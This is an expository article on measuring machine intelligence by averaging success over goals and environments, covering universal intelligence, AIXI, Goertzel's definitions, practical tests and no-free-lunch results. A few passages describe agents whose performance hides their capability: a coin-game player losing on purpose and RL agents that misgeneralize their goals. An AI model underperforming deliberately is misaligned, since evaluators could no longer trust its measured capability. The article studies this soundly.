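# Measuring capability by averaging over goals supplied at runtime

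## Goals, rewards and the average score

Averaging over goals supplied at runtime is a way of measuring general competence. A tester gives a system a goal when the test begins, records how well the system achieves it, repeats this with many other goals, and averages the results. Researchers use such measures in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards. They test language models in much the same way when they give them a list of written tasks and report the share completed. Several formal definitions of machine intelligence are also averages over goals, environments, or both.

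A chess program may beat every human player and be useless for anything else, so its record at chess is poor evidence of general competence. A system's record over many goals supplied at runtime looks like better evidence. Such a test also seems to separate what a system can do from what it is trying to do, which a single-goal test does not, though it is harder to say whether it really does so.

### Basic vocabulary

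An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on its observations and instructions. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the environment, or to each history of states and actions, to measure how well the agent is doing.

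*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, illustrates these terms with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. "Always guess one" is a policy. With fair coins it is the best policy, because it wins half the rounds on average, while always guessing zero or always guessing two wins a quarter.

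A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only as a step towards a final goal. An agent's *values* are all of its final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island. It would take up any other aim only because it helped with the counting. An agent's final goals may differ from the reward function of the test it is taking. In the coin game, a player who wants the other side to keep its money can guess "none" in every round, and the player's winnings will look like those of someone who does not understand coins.

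That player shows why we need two more terms. *Performance* is what a system achieves in a test. *Capability* is what it could achieve if it fully applied its abilities to the goal. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test only because the wording of the question confuses her. The test checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken. For machine learning, *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". The definition depends heavily on that last word, and the quotation marks are warranted because it is hard to say what trying means for a machine.

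A system may also fall short because of a *propensity*, a tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. Its allocations are worse than they need to be, although it could find the best ones if those attributes were absent.

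### Three ways to give an agent a goal

Legg and Hutter start from an informal idea of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They grant that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. So the agent needs a goal and a way to know what that goal is, and they consider three such ways.

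The designer can build the goal into the agent. This is simple, but it limits each agent to one goal, and a measure of general ability should allow for more flexible agents.

The tester can state the goal in language, which works well for people. Legg and Hutter rejected this approach because they wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, and they could not assume that every machine would have a good command of language. They point out that explaining the task does little even with a dog or a cat.

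The remaining way is to signal the goal by reward. An extra input channel gives the agent a single number indicating how good its present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" uses this method. It assumes almost nothing about the agent, and animal trainers rely on it when they hand out food for the right behaviour. It also makes tests easy to specify, because the environment issues the reward, so a full description of the environment includes the goal.

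Legg and Hutter regard reward as a blend of the other two methods. They remark that the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, because the agent always seeks more reward, as the animal perhaps always seeks more treats. In a broad sense, though, the goal can be almost anything, because the tester decides what brings the reward. One environment may reward winning a game and the next solving a puzzle, and the agent has to do whichever is rewarded.

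Conveying a task through rewards has a drawback, which they acknowledge in their discussion of animal testing. An agent that has to work out the task from rewards must both find out what the tester wants and do it, so a poor result may come from failing at either.

A goal supplied at runtime removes the first of these problems, or at least reduces it to reading an instruction. The agent receives the goal as an input when the test begins. The input may be a sentence, a target position or a reward function written out in full. An agent whose behaviour depends on such an input is a *goal-conditioned agent*. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such an agent as a policy that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. The paper describes the environment without a reward function, so the goal comes entirely from outside the environment,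 and it measures success by the probability that the agent achieves the goal. Its class of goals includes following instructions. In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought it too strong to assume that an agent could be given its goal as an instruction, but this is now the normal way of using a language model.

### One fixed reward, or many goals

Chess engines are tested against one fixed reward. The Stockfish team, which develops a free chess engine, reported in 2026 that version 19 had gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, a rating computed from game results, and had won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. These figures are precise and measure what interests chess players. The openings and the opponent's moves vary from game to game, but the goal is always to win at chess. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be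 a formidable player, while Deep Blue, an older IBM chess machine, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

A test that supplies the goal at runtime varies the goal as well. Write $V(\pi, g, \mu)$ for the expected success of an agent with policy $\pi$ when the tester gives it goal $g$ in environment $\mu$. The *average score* is then

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p,\; \mu \sim q}\big[\,V(\pi, g, \mu)\,\big].$$

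Here $p$ is the *goal distribution*, which gives the weight of each goal in the average, and $q$ gives the weight of each environment in a stated set. For finite sets, the tester multiplies each success rate by the weights of its goal and environment, then adds up the results. Where a goal makes sense only in some environments, the tester has to draw the environment first and then a goal that is possible there. A test with one fixed reward is the special case in which a single goal has all the weight.

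*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) had already defined intelligence as the capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one distribution over goals and another over environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for "universal intelligence" averages only over environments, because each environment includes its own goal.

Reinforcement learning uses simple versions of the formula. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) draws a target state from a goal distribution and maximises the probability that the agent is in that state at the end of the episode. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also draws a goal for each episode, but it adds up rewards over the episode and discounts later ones, so an agent that reaches the goal sooner can score higher. The weights are often equal. For instance,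 *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises its results as an unweighted average over a set of navigation and manipulation tasks.

### Four rooms

A small example shows what such an average can hide. A building has four rooms, A, B, C and D. At the start of each trial, the tester names one of them to the agent. The agent scores 1 if it ends the trial in that room and 0 otherwise. There is one environment and four goals, each weighted one quarter.

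Three agents take the test. The *told agent* acts on the instruction and reaches the named room 90% of the time, whichever room it is. The *fixed-goal agent* navigates perfectly but always goes to A. The *random agent* is equally likely to end up in any of the rooms.

| Agent | Told A | Told B | Told C | Told D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
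| Fixed-goal agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Random agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The told agent has a much higher average than the other two, which seems right. But the last column alone doesn't distinguish the fixed-goal agent from the random walker, because their averages are the same. The fixed-goal agent is the best navigator of the three and always reaches the room it is heading for, while the random walker has no ability to navigate.

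The tester could show the difference between the two agents by publishing all four success rates. A test with a single fixed goal would also separate them, but the ranking would depend on which goal the tester chose. The fixed-goal agent would get a perfect score and win if the only task were to reach A, but it would score zero and finish behind the random agent if the only task were to reach B.

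Replacing the average with a guarantee that covers every goal doesn't help either. Richens and colleagues rate an agent by a failure rate $\delta$, which requires its chance of success on each goal in the set to be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best any agent could achieve. In the four rooms, the best possible chance is 1, so the smallest $\delta$ that fits is 0.1 for the told agent, 0.75 for the random agent and 1 for the fixed-goal agent. This measure separates the random agent from the fixed-goal agent, but it ranks the fixed-goal agent lower even though that agent navigates better.

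Signalling the goal by reward would make the problem worse at first. Suppose the tester names no room and rewards the agent at the end of a trial only if it is in the right one. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the right one, every agent that ends the first trial in one of them has a one-in-four chance of success, however skilled it is. The told agent's advantage could show only in later trials, once it had found out which room is rewarded.

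The fixed-goal agent is hypothetical, but real agents have failed in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin, an agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level generally went past it to the end when the coin was moved. The parallel with the four rooms is not exact, because these agents were not told a goal and had only the visible cheese or coin to indicate it. Reward alone does not distinguish an agent that skilfully reaches the wrong place from one that gets stuck, so Langosco and colleagues had to count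 the two outcomes separately. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the agent had settled on one destination because its training gave it so little reason to attend to any other.

The average score measures how well an agent performs when somebody else chooses the destination. A high score takes both the skill to reach a room and a readiness to act on the instruction. The fixed-goal agent's score of 0.25 is a correct record of that performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says that capability evaluations focus on what AI systems can and cannot do. Read that way, the score would wrongly imply that the agent can hardly find its way around.

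The second question is what the score shows about values. Legg and Hutter's remark about reward applies to the told agent too. Its goal, "end in the room that the tester names", never changes, although it may seem to have no values of its own, or to take on new ones with every trial, because the room changes. The agent may pursue that goal for its own sake or only because obedience brings it something else, and it would score 0.9 either way. This matters for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A high average shows that one agent can use its skill for many goals that other people give it. It is an open question whether it also shows that the same skill could belong to agents with many different final goals.

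## Definitions of intelligence as an average over goals and environments

The formula for the average score doesn't specify the weights, so a tester can choose whichever suit the job. Defining intelligence by such an average requires justifying one set of weights for all agents. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer could simulate and give simpler ones more weight. They call the resulting number *universal intelligence*.

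### Building universal intelligence

The construction begins with one agent, $\pi$, in one environment, $\mu$. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and this continues indefinitely. Either may behave randomly, so the agent's policy gives the probability of each action after any history, and the environment gives the probability of each observation and reward.

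Total reward is an incomplete measure of how well an agent has done, because it depends on how many steps are counted. Legg and Hutter compare a quick agent, which soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, with an explorer, which earns 0.2 per step for the first 80 steps and 1 per step after that. After 100 steps, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 steps, the explorer is ahead, with 936 to the quick agent's 900 or so.

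Researchers usually deal with this by discounting: they multiply a reward $i$ steps away by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Any such horizon is too short for some task, and each value of $\gamma$ would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward:

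$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Big] \le 1.$$

An environment may give most of its reward early or late, so the environment now determines how much acting quickly matters.

Legg and Hutter define the set of environments, $E$, as all the *computable* ones, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Nobody could run an uncomputable environment in a test, and most of them would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, an environment can include a fair coin, because a program can calculate that heads has probability one half even though it can't predict each toss.

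The set $E$ is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. The measure should give a higher average score to an agent that tries simple explanations first, and it does this by giving simple environments more weight.

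*Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, makes "simple" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine, which one can think of as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop will print it, while most irregular strings of that length need a program about as long as themselves. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

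$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The measure ranks agents just as an average would, though it is not quite an average because its weights add up to less than 1. The ranking depends to some extent on the reference machine.

Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a highly complex environment, with intricate relationships between actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result there.

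The formula has no symbol for a goal because the rewards in $\mu$ already define one. The same building counts as two environments if the reward is in room A in one and room B in the other, so the single weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ replaces the separate distributions over goals and environments in the average score. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and issues the rewards, but they include it in the environment for convenience. In both frameworks, the goal lies outside the agent. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), which compares definitions of general intelligence, criticises this approach for implicitly treating intelligence as separable from goals.

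### Two rooms

In a simple example, a building has two rooms, A and B, and two environments differ only in which room contains the reward. The environment with the reward in A has $K = 3$, and the one with the reward in B has $K = 5$. (Real programs would be much longer.) The agent enters one room per trial. A correct choice in the first trial gives a reward of 0.4, and correct choices in all the later trials add 0.6, so the total cannot exceed 1.

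One agent always goes to A. It earns 1 where A pays and nothing where B pays, so these two environments add

$$2^{-3} \times 1 + 2^{-5} \times 0 = 0.125$$

to its universal intelligence. The other agent learns. Nothing tells it in advance which room pays, so it tosses a coin in the first trial and from then on goes wherever the reward is. It expects 0.2 from the first trial and 0.6 from the rest, which makes 0.8 in either environment, and the two together add

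$$0.8 \times (0.125 + 0.03125) = 0.125.$$

The scores are equal, although the learner can achieve either goal and its rival only one. Always going to A scores well because the environment where A is the goal has four times the weight of the other. The learner loses 0.2 because it doesn't know at the start which room to enter, not because it has trouble finding its way around the building.

Legg and Hutter expect learners to outscore specialists over the whole of $E$. They consider an agent that records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This crude learner should outscore the chess machine Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in a huge number of environments, whereas Deep Blue does well only at chess, which gets little weight because it is complex. The scores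 would be much closer if the specialist's task were very simple, as the two rooms show.

Longer memory and planning should raise the score further. One of Legg and Hutter's test cases rewards the agent for doing something different from what it did last time, which the table learner cannot do because it does not remember its own last action. In another, set on a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward at every step, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down one step later. Climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward over two steps as resting, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will rest. Legg and Hutter argue for these rankings informally. They cannot calculate the scores, because no program can compute $K$ in general.

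### AIXI

The learner in the two rooms could do better without being told which room gives rewards. If it knew the weights, it would try A first, because the environment where A gives rewards has four times the weight of the other, and move to B only if A gave none. It would then earn 1 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, for a contribution of $0.125 + 0.6 \times 0.03125 = 0.14375$. No agent that has to discover the rewarding room for itself can get more from this pair.

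AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before the measure existed, applies the same reasoning to all computable environments at once. Before each action, it weights every environment that could have produced its history so far by $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and by how well that environment predicted the history. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible way of continuing and takes the first action of the best one.

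AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by construction. $\Upsilon$ is an agent's expected reward when environments are weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise exactly that quantity. Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that $\Upsilon$ is a good definition. Better evidence comes from theorems Legg and Hutter cite about AIXI, such as the result that its performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

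Even AIXI would not succeed everywhere. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the man shoots the player for saying it. An intelligent player will have learnt to say "yes" by then, while a dim one may survive by luck. An agent scores highly by choosing what is most likely to work given the evidence so far, with a preference for simple explanations.

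Nobody can build AIXI because it needs $K$, and even with $K$, calculating expected rewards would be hopeless. A computable variant, AIXI*tl*, searches through all programs up to a set length and running time at every step. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls AIXI*tl* completely infeasible too, but useful as an ideal that practical algorithms can approximate with cleverer search.

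### Separate weights for goals and environments

The same review by Goertzel restates two definitions from 2010 that take the goal out of the environment again. A goal $g$ is a function that assigns a reward to any finite history. The agent receives the current goal as an additional input, and this goal determines the rewards that it gets. The environments have a distribution $\nu$. A second set of weights, $\gamma(g,\mu)$, gives the importance of goal $g$ in environment $\mu$, so a goal that makes no sense in some environment can have weight zero there. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with discounting.)

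Goals also have natural time-scales. It may be fair to judge an attempt to cross a room after a minute, but not an attempt to write a book. Goertzel therefore adds a switch, $\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)$, which is 1 if it makes sense to assess goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over a period of length $|T|$, and 0 if it does not. With $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ for the expected reward during the interval $T$, the *pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent is

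$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T},$$

provided that the sum converges.

The two rooms now make up one environment with two goals. The tester chooses the weight of each goal, whereas in Legg and Hutter's definition the weights follow from the lengths of programs. Suppose for now that both agents ignore the new input and behave as before. With equal weights, the agent that always goes to A scores 0.5 and the learner scores 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, they tie at 0.8. This is the same tie as before, because complexities of 3 and 5 bits also give A four times the weight of B.

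Goertzel wanted this freedom because the intelligence of people and of practical AI systems combines some universality with specialisation in particular goals and environments. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that this mixture is to be expected, because the structure of any intelligence with limited resources will partly reflect the tasks and surroundings in which it arose. The drawback is that an agent's pragmatic general intelligence is defined only relative to $\nu$ and $\gamma$, so two testers with different distributions may rank the same agents differently without either being wrong.

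The other definition, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, takes computing effort into account. Let $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ be the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of computing resources on a goal. Then

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}\,\Big[\sum_{Q} \frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\Big].$$

An agent that earns 0.5 with one unit of effort scores 0.5, which ranks it above a more successful agent that earns 0.8 with four units and scores 0.2.

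Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficiency in the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" means, but someone paying for the computing may still prefer a measure that includes efficiency. Goertzel gives separate definitions with and without efficiency, so a reader can accept one without the other.

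Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, which measures how evenly an agent's success is spread over goals and environments. It is the entropy of that spread, which is zero when all the success comes from a single goal and environment. In the two rooms with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent that always goes to A has a breadth of zero and the learner has about 0.72 bits, if both spend the same effort on each goal. Breadth therefore distinguishes two agents with the same average. It cannot replace the average, though, because an agent that enters rooms at random has the same breadth as the learner.

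### From definitions to tests

Universal intelligence involves infinitely many environments, endless interaction and the uncomputable quantity $K$. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue that turning it into a practical test takes more than drawing a finite sample of environments, stopping each run after a while and using a computable substitute for $K$. By their estimate, the sixteen or so environments with complexity up to 4 would carry about 95% of the weight, so an examinee who was brilliant at hard problems but careless with trivial ones would score badly. Many of the simple environments would also be useless for a test because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

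They therefore accept only environments that meet two conditions. The agent must always be able to change its reward within a set number of steps, whatever it has done before. Rewards must also range from −1 to 1, with an expected total of zero for an agent that acts at random, so that a positive score indicates more than luck. In place of $K$ they use a measure that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program, so slow environments count as more complex.

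Their *anytime test* adapts to the examinee, who may be a person, an ape or a program of unknown speed. It starts at complexity level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond. In each round the examinee gets a new environment at the current level and acts until the time runs out. The test then multiplies the level by $1 + R/2$, where $R$ is the average reward in that round, and increases the time limit by half. From level 8, a reward of 0.5 leads to level 10 and a reward of −0.5 to level 6. The tester can stop at any point, and the score is the average reward over all the environments used.

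The score does not include the level reached, but a capable agent soon faces harder environments and must succeed in them to keep its average up. Linking the level to the size of the reward also prevents a form of cheating. If every failure lowered the level by the same amount, an agent could earn nearly 1 on an easy problem, narrowly fail the next to get back to easy ones, and repeat this indefinitely. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also guard against an agent that acts at random until its average happens to be good and then stops, by dropping the most recent successes from the calculation as time passes without an action.

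The published starting values put slow examinees at a disadvantage. The first 35 environments last less than a second each and take about three seconds in total. A one-hour test has time for only 52 environments, so a person who needs a second to act would get zero in two thirds of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters more in a short test, and they let the tester start from a longer time if something is already known about the examinee. Their table for a random agent, a human and a superintelligent agent gives expected rather than measured results. They leave open how long a reliable assessment of a human or an ape would take.

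In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) ran an experiment using environments generated by random programs in a version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs appear more often and the sample needs no further weights. An agent's score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled programs. Several programs can define the same environment, and all of them add to its weight, not just the shortest.

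Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, which removes about 10% of them. They also drop the rule that total reward may not exceed 1, because they cannot check whether a program satisfies it. Instead, each trial has a fixed length and each reward lies between −100 and 100.

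Legg and Veness also use the first bit of each program to set whether all its rewards switch sign, and they run every program both ways. A random agent then averages zero, as intended. Any agent that ignores reward also averages zero, however skilled it is, because it loses in one run whatever it gains in the other. An agent like the one that always goes to room A would therefore score the same as the random agent.

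They tested six agents:

- Random, which takes actions at random.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), which estimates the long-term reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.
- HLQ(λ), a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulation.

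Each test ran every agent on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which took too much computation to run that often. In trials of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in the order of the list, and MC-AIXI scored highest. Shorter trials lowered every agent's score. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its richer model takes longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when Legg and Veness let it run more simulations before each action. Giving it a larger model helped only up to a certain size, at least in trials of 50,000 steps.

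Legg and Veness had expected this order, and they accept that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. They showed that a rough version of $\Upsilon$ can be computed and gives sensible results for familiar algorithms. The ranking also held under small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols, but they tried only one basic design. The worry that trivial environments would dominate the test was partly justified, since almost 40% of the programs they generated were at most ten symbols long. But a significant share had 20 or more symbols, and by about 30 symbols the researchers themselves could not make sense of many of the environments.

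Legg and Veness also report a test by Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and others, in which people and a simple Q-learning program interacted with environments of three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

### Discovering the goal or being told it

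In universal intelligence, the anytime test and AIQ, reward is the only way an agent learns what the tester wants. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe chose reward for the same reason as Legg and Hutter. In Goertzel's definitions, the agent receives the goal itself as well as the rewards that follow from it.

The two-room example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one agent learns from reward, as before, but cannot interpret a stated goal. Another always obeys a stated goal but learns nothing from reward, and enters rooms at random when it has no instructions. Both can find their way around the building without difficulty. Their expected rewards, which are the same whichever room gives the reward, are as follows.

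| Agent | Reward only | Stated goal and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from reward, cannot read the goal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reads the goal, does not learn from reward | 0.5 | 1 |

The two agents' ranking reverses although neither has changed. Without a stated goal, the score partly reflects the ability to learn from experience which actions earn reward. Legg and Hutter count that ability as part of intelligence, which they describe as adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. Legg and Veness likewise criticize an older test based on completing letter sequences because it gives the examinee nothing to explore. A machine gets no credit for being able to follow an instruction instead of learning by trial and error, and an agent that does not pursue reward may get no credit at all.

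Telling the agent its goal removes the need to search for it, but the agent must understand what it is told. Goertzel's formula takes the goal as an input and does not specify how the tester encodes it, so an agent may score badly only because it cannot read the encoding. An agent that is told which room has the reward would also still have to explore an unfamiliar building to find that room, so its score would depend partly on how fast it learns.

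## How the weighting of goals decides who scores higher

In the four rooms, the fixed-goal agent, which always goes to room A, tied with the random agent because every room had the same weight. If the tester instead gives A a weight of 0.7 and each of the other rooms 0.1, the fixed-goal agent scores 0.7. The told agent still scores 0.9 and the random agent 0.25, because each does equally well whichever room the tester names. If A has a weight above 0.9, the fixed-goal agent comes first, even though none of the agents has changed.

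Equal weights can still favour one agent, because the scores depend on how the tester lists the goals. Suppose room A is also the warmest room, the only one with a window and the one nearest the stairs, and the tester adds an instruction for each of these descriptions. Four of the seven instructions now lead to A, so with equal weights on the instructions, the fixed-goal agent scores 4/7, or about 0.57.

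### Drawing the rewards at random

A tester could try to be neutral by drawing the goals at random from all possible reward functions. Suppose a building has $n$ rooms. Before each trial, the tester draws a reward for every room, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent gets the reward for the room where it ends up.

An agent that doesn't know the rewards expects 1/2 whatever it does, because its choice cannot depend on them and every room is worth 1/2 on average. The fixed-goal agent and the random agent therefore tie again. An agent that is told the rewards and chooses perfectly gets the largest of the $n$ draws. The largest is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^n$, so the agent expects

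$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With four rooms, that is 0.8.

The 0.8 may look like a measure of pure skill, but it relies on an agreement between the tester and the agent. The agent receives a list such as 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, takes the numbers to refer to A, B, C and D in that order, and goes to B. Now suppose the tester shuffles the order at random and keeps it secret. The agent still goes to B, but B is equally likely to have any of the four rewards. One time in four the agent gets the largest, which averages 0.8. Otherwise it gets one of the other three, which average 0.4. Its expected reward is

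$$\tfrac14 \times 0.8 + \tfrac34 \times 0.4 = 0.5,$$

the same as if it had received no list at all. It can still compare numbers and find its way to the room it has chosen.

There are 24 possible orders, and for each of them some agent would read the list correctly and score 0.8. If the agent gets no feedback from which it could work out the order, every way of reading the list has the same average score over all the orders. So the average score reflects skill only because the goal message has an agreed meaning. A tester who writes the goals in English is choosing to give credit for reading English.

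The uniform distribution is also a choice. If one room had a reward of 1 and the others 0, the perfect agent would score 1 and the uninformed ones would score 0.25. Researchers who train agents on randomly drawn reward functions also have to choose a distribution.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a general result of this kind in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider algorithms that search for a high or low value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time, without repeating any. There are finitely many points and possible values. If every possible function has equal weight, all such algorithms perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values they have found. For example, hill climbing, which moves towards higher values, is on average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves towards lower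 ones.

This is because, under equal weights, an algorithm can't use the values it has already seen to predict the values elsewhere. The same is true of the rooms with random rewards. An uninformed agent that can look into two rooms and keep the better reward has an expected reward of 2/3, however it picks the second room.

The theorem doesn't apply to the told agent because that agent learns about the rewards before it tries any room. Shuffling the list removes that advantage. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that agents tie exactly when the weighting gives the same weight to any two functions that differ only in which point has which value. The secret shuffle meets this condition, and so does the original four-room test if the tester rewards one room at random without naming it. An agent then needs 2.5 tries on average to find the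 reward, whatever order it searches in. But with a weight of 0.7 on A, starting with A takes 1.6 tries on average, and leaving A until last takes 3.4.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Igel and Toussaint show that a weighting chosen at random meets the condition with probability zero. Even limiting how much neighbouring values may differ breaks it. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, also finds the condition implausible for real problems, because a problem and its opposite are not equally likely to come up. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody has to believe in equal weights, which he treats as a tool for analysis. But knowing that the real weights are unequal does not show which algorithm they favour, and averaging over all possible weightings makes the algorithms tie again.

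These positions are compatible. Some agents really are better than others at the problems people have, and a test can detect this if its weights reflect those problems. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have worked on it for thousands of person-years and have presumably fitted their algorithms to the versions that interest them. A test that gave equal weight to every conceivable problem would not show the advantage of those algorithms.

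### Reward and punishment

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1, and pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. Each agent also has a mirror image, which responds to punishments as the original responds to rewards.

The length of programs on the reference machine determines the weights. If the machine gives both environments in each pair the same complexity, an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores, and an agent that ignores reward scores exactly zero, as in Legg and Veness's test. Alexander and Hutter show how to build such a machine by starting every program with a keyword that sets the sign of its rewards, as the first bit does in that test.

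Agents can still score differently under this balance because a positive number always counts in their favour, and they can rely on that. Alexander and Hutter also imagine an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each interaction to decide whether to act as a given agent or as its mirror image, and this agent scores zero. An agent that couldn't tell whether a positive signal meant reward or punishment would be in the same position as one that couldn't tell which room each number referred to.

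They leave open whether to ignore the sign of the final score. Doing so would give an agent that reliably collects punishments as much credit as one that reliably collects rewards. In the four rooms with random rewards, an agent that always picks the worst room has an expected reward of only 0.2, but it needs the same information and navigation as the agent that always picks the best room and has an expected reward of 0.8. A tester who wants useful work will rank the two agents far apart, but a tester interested in skill may not.

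### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little in some uses of Kolmogorov complexity, such as predicting a sequence. But a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

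*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of weights can bring AIXI's score close to zero. The paper uses a version of the measure with discounted rewards and scores between 0 and 1. AIXI is sure of the highest score only if the measure's weights are based on the same universal Turing machine as AIXI's own. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment gets 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

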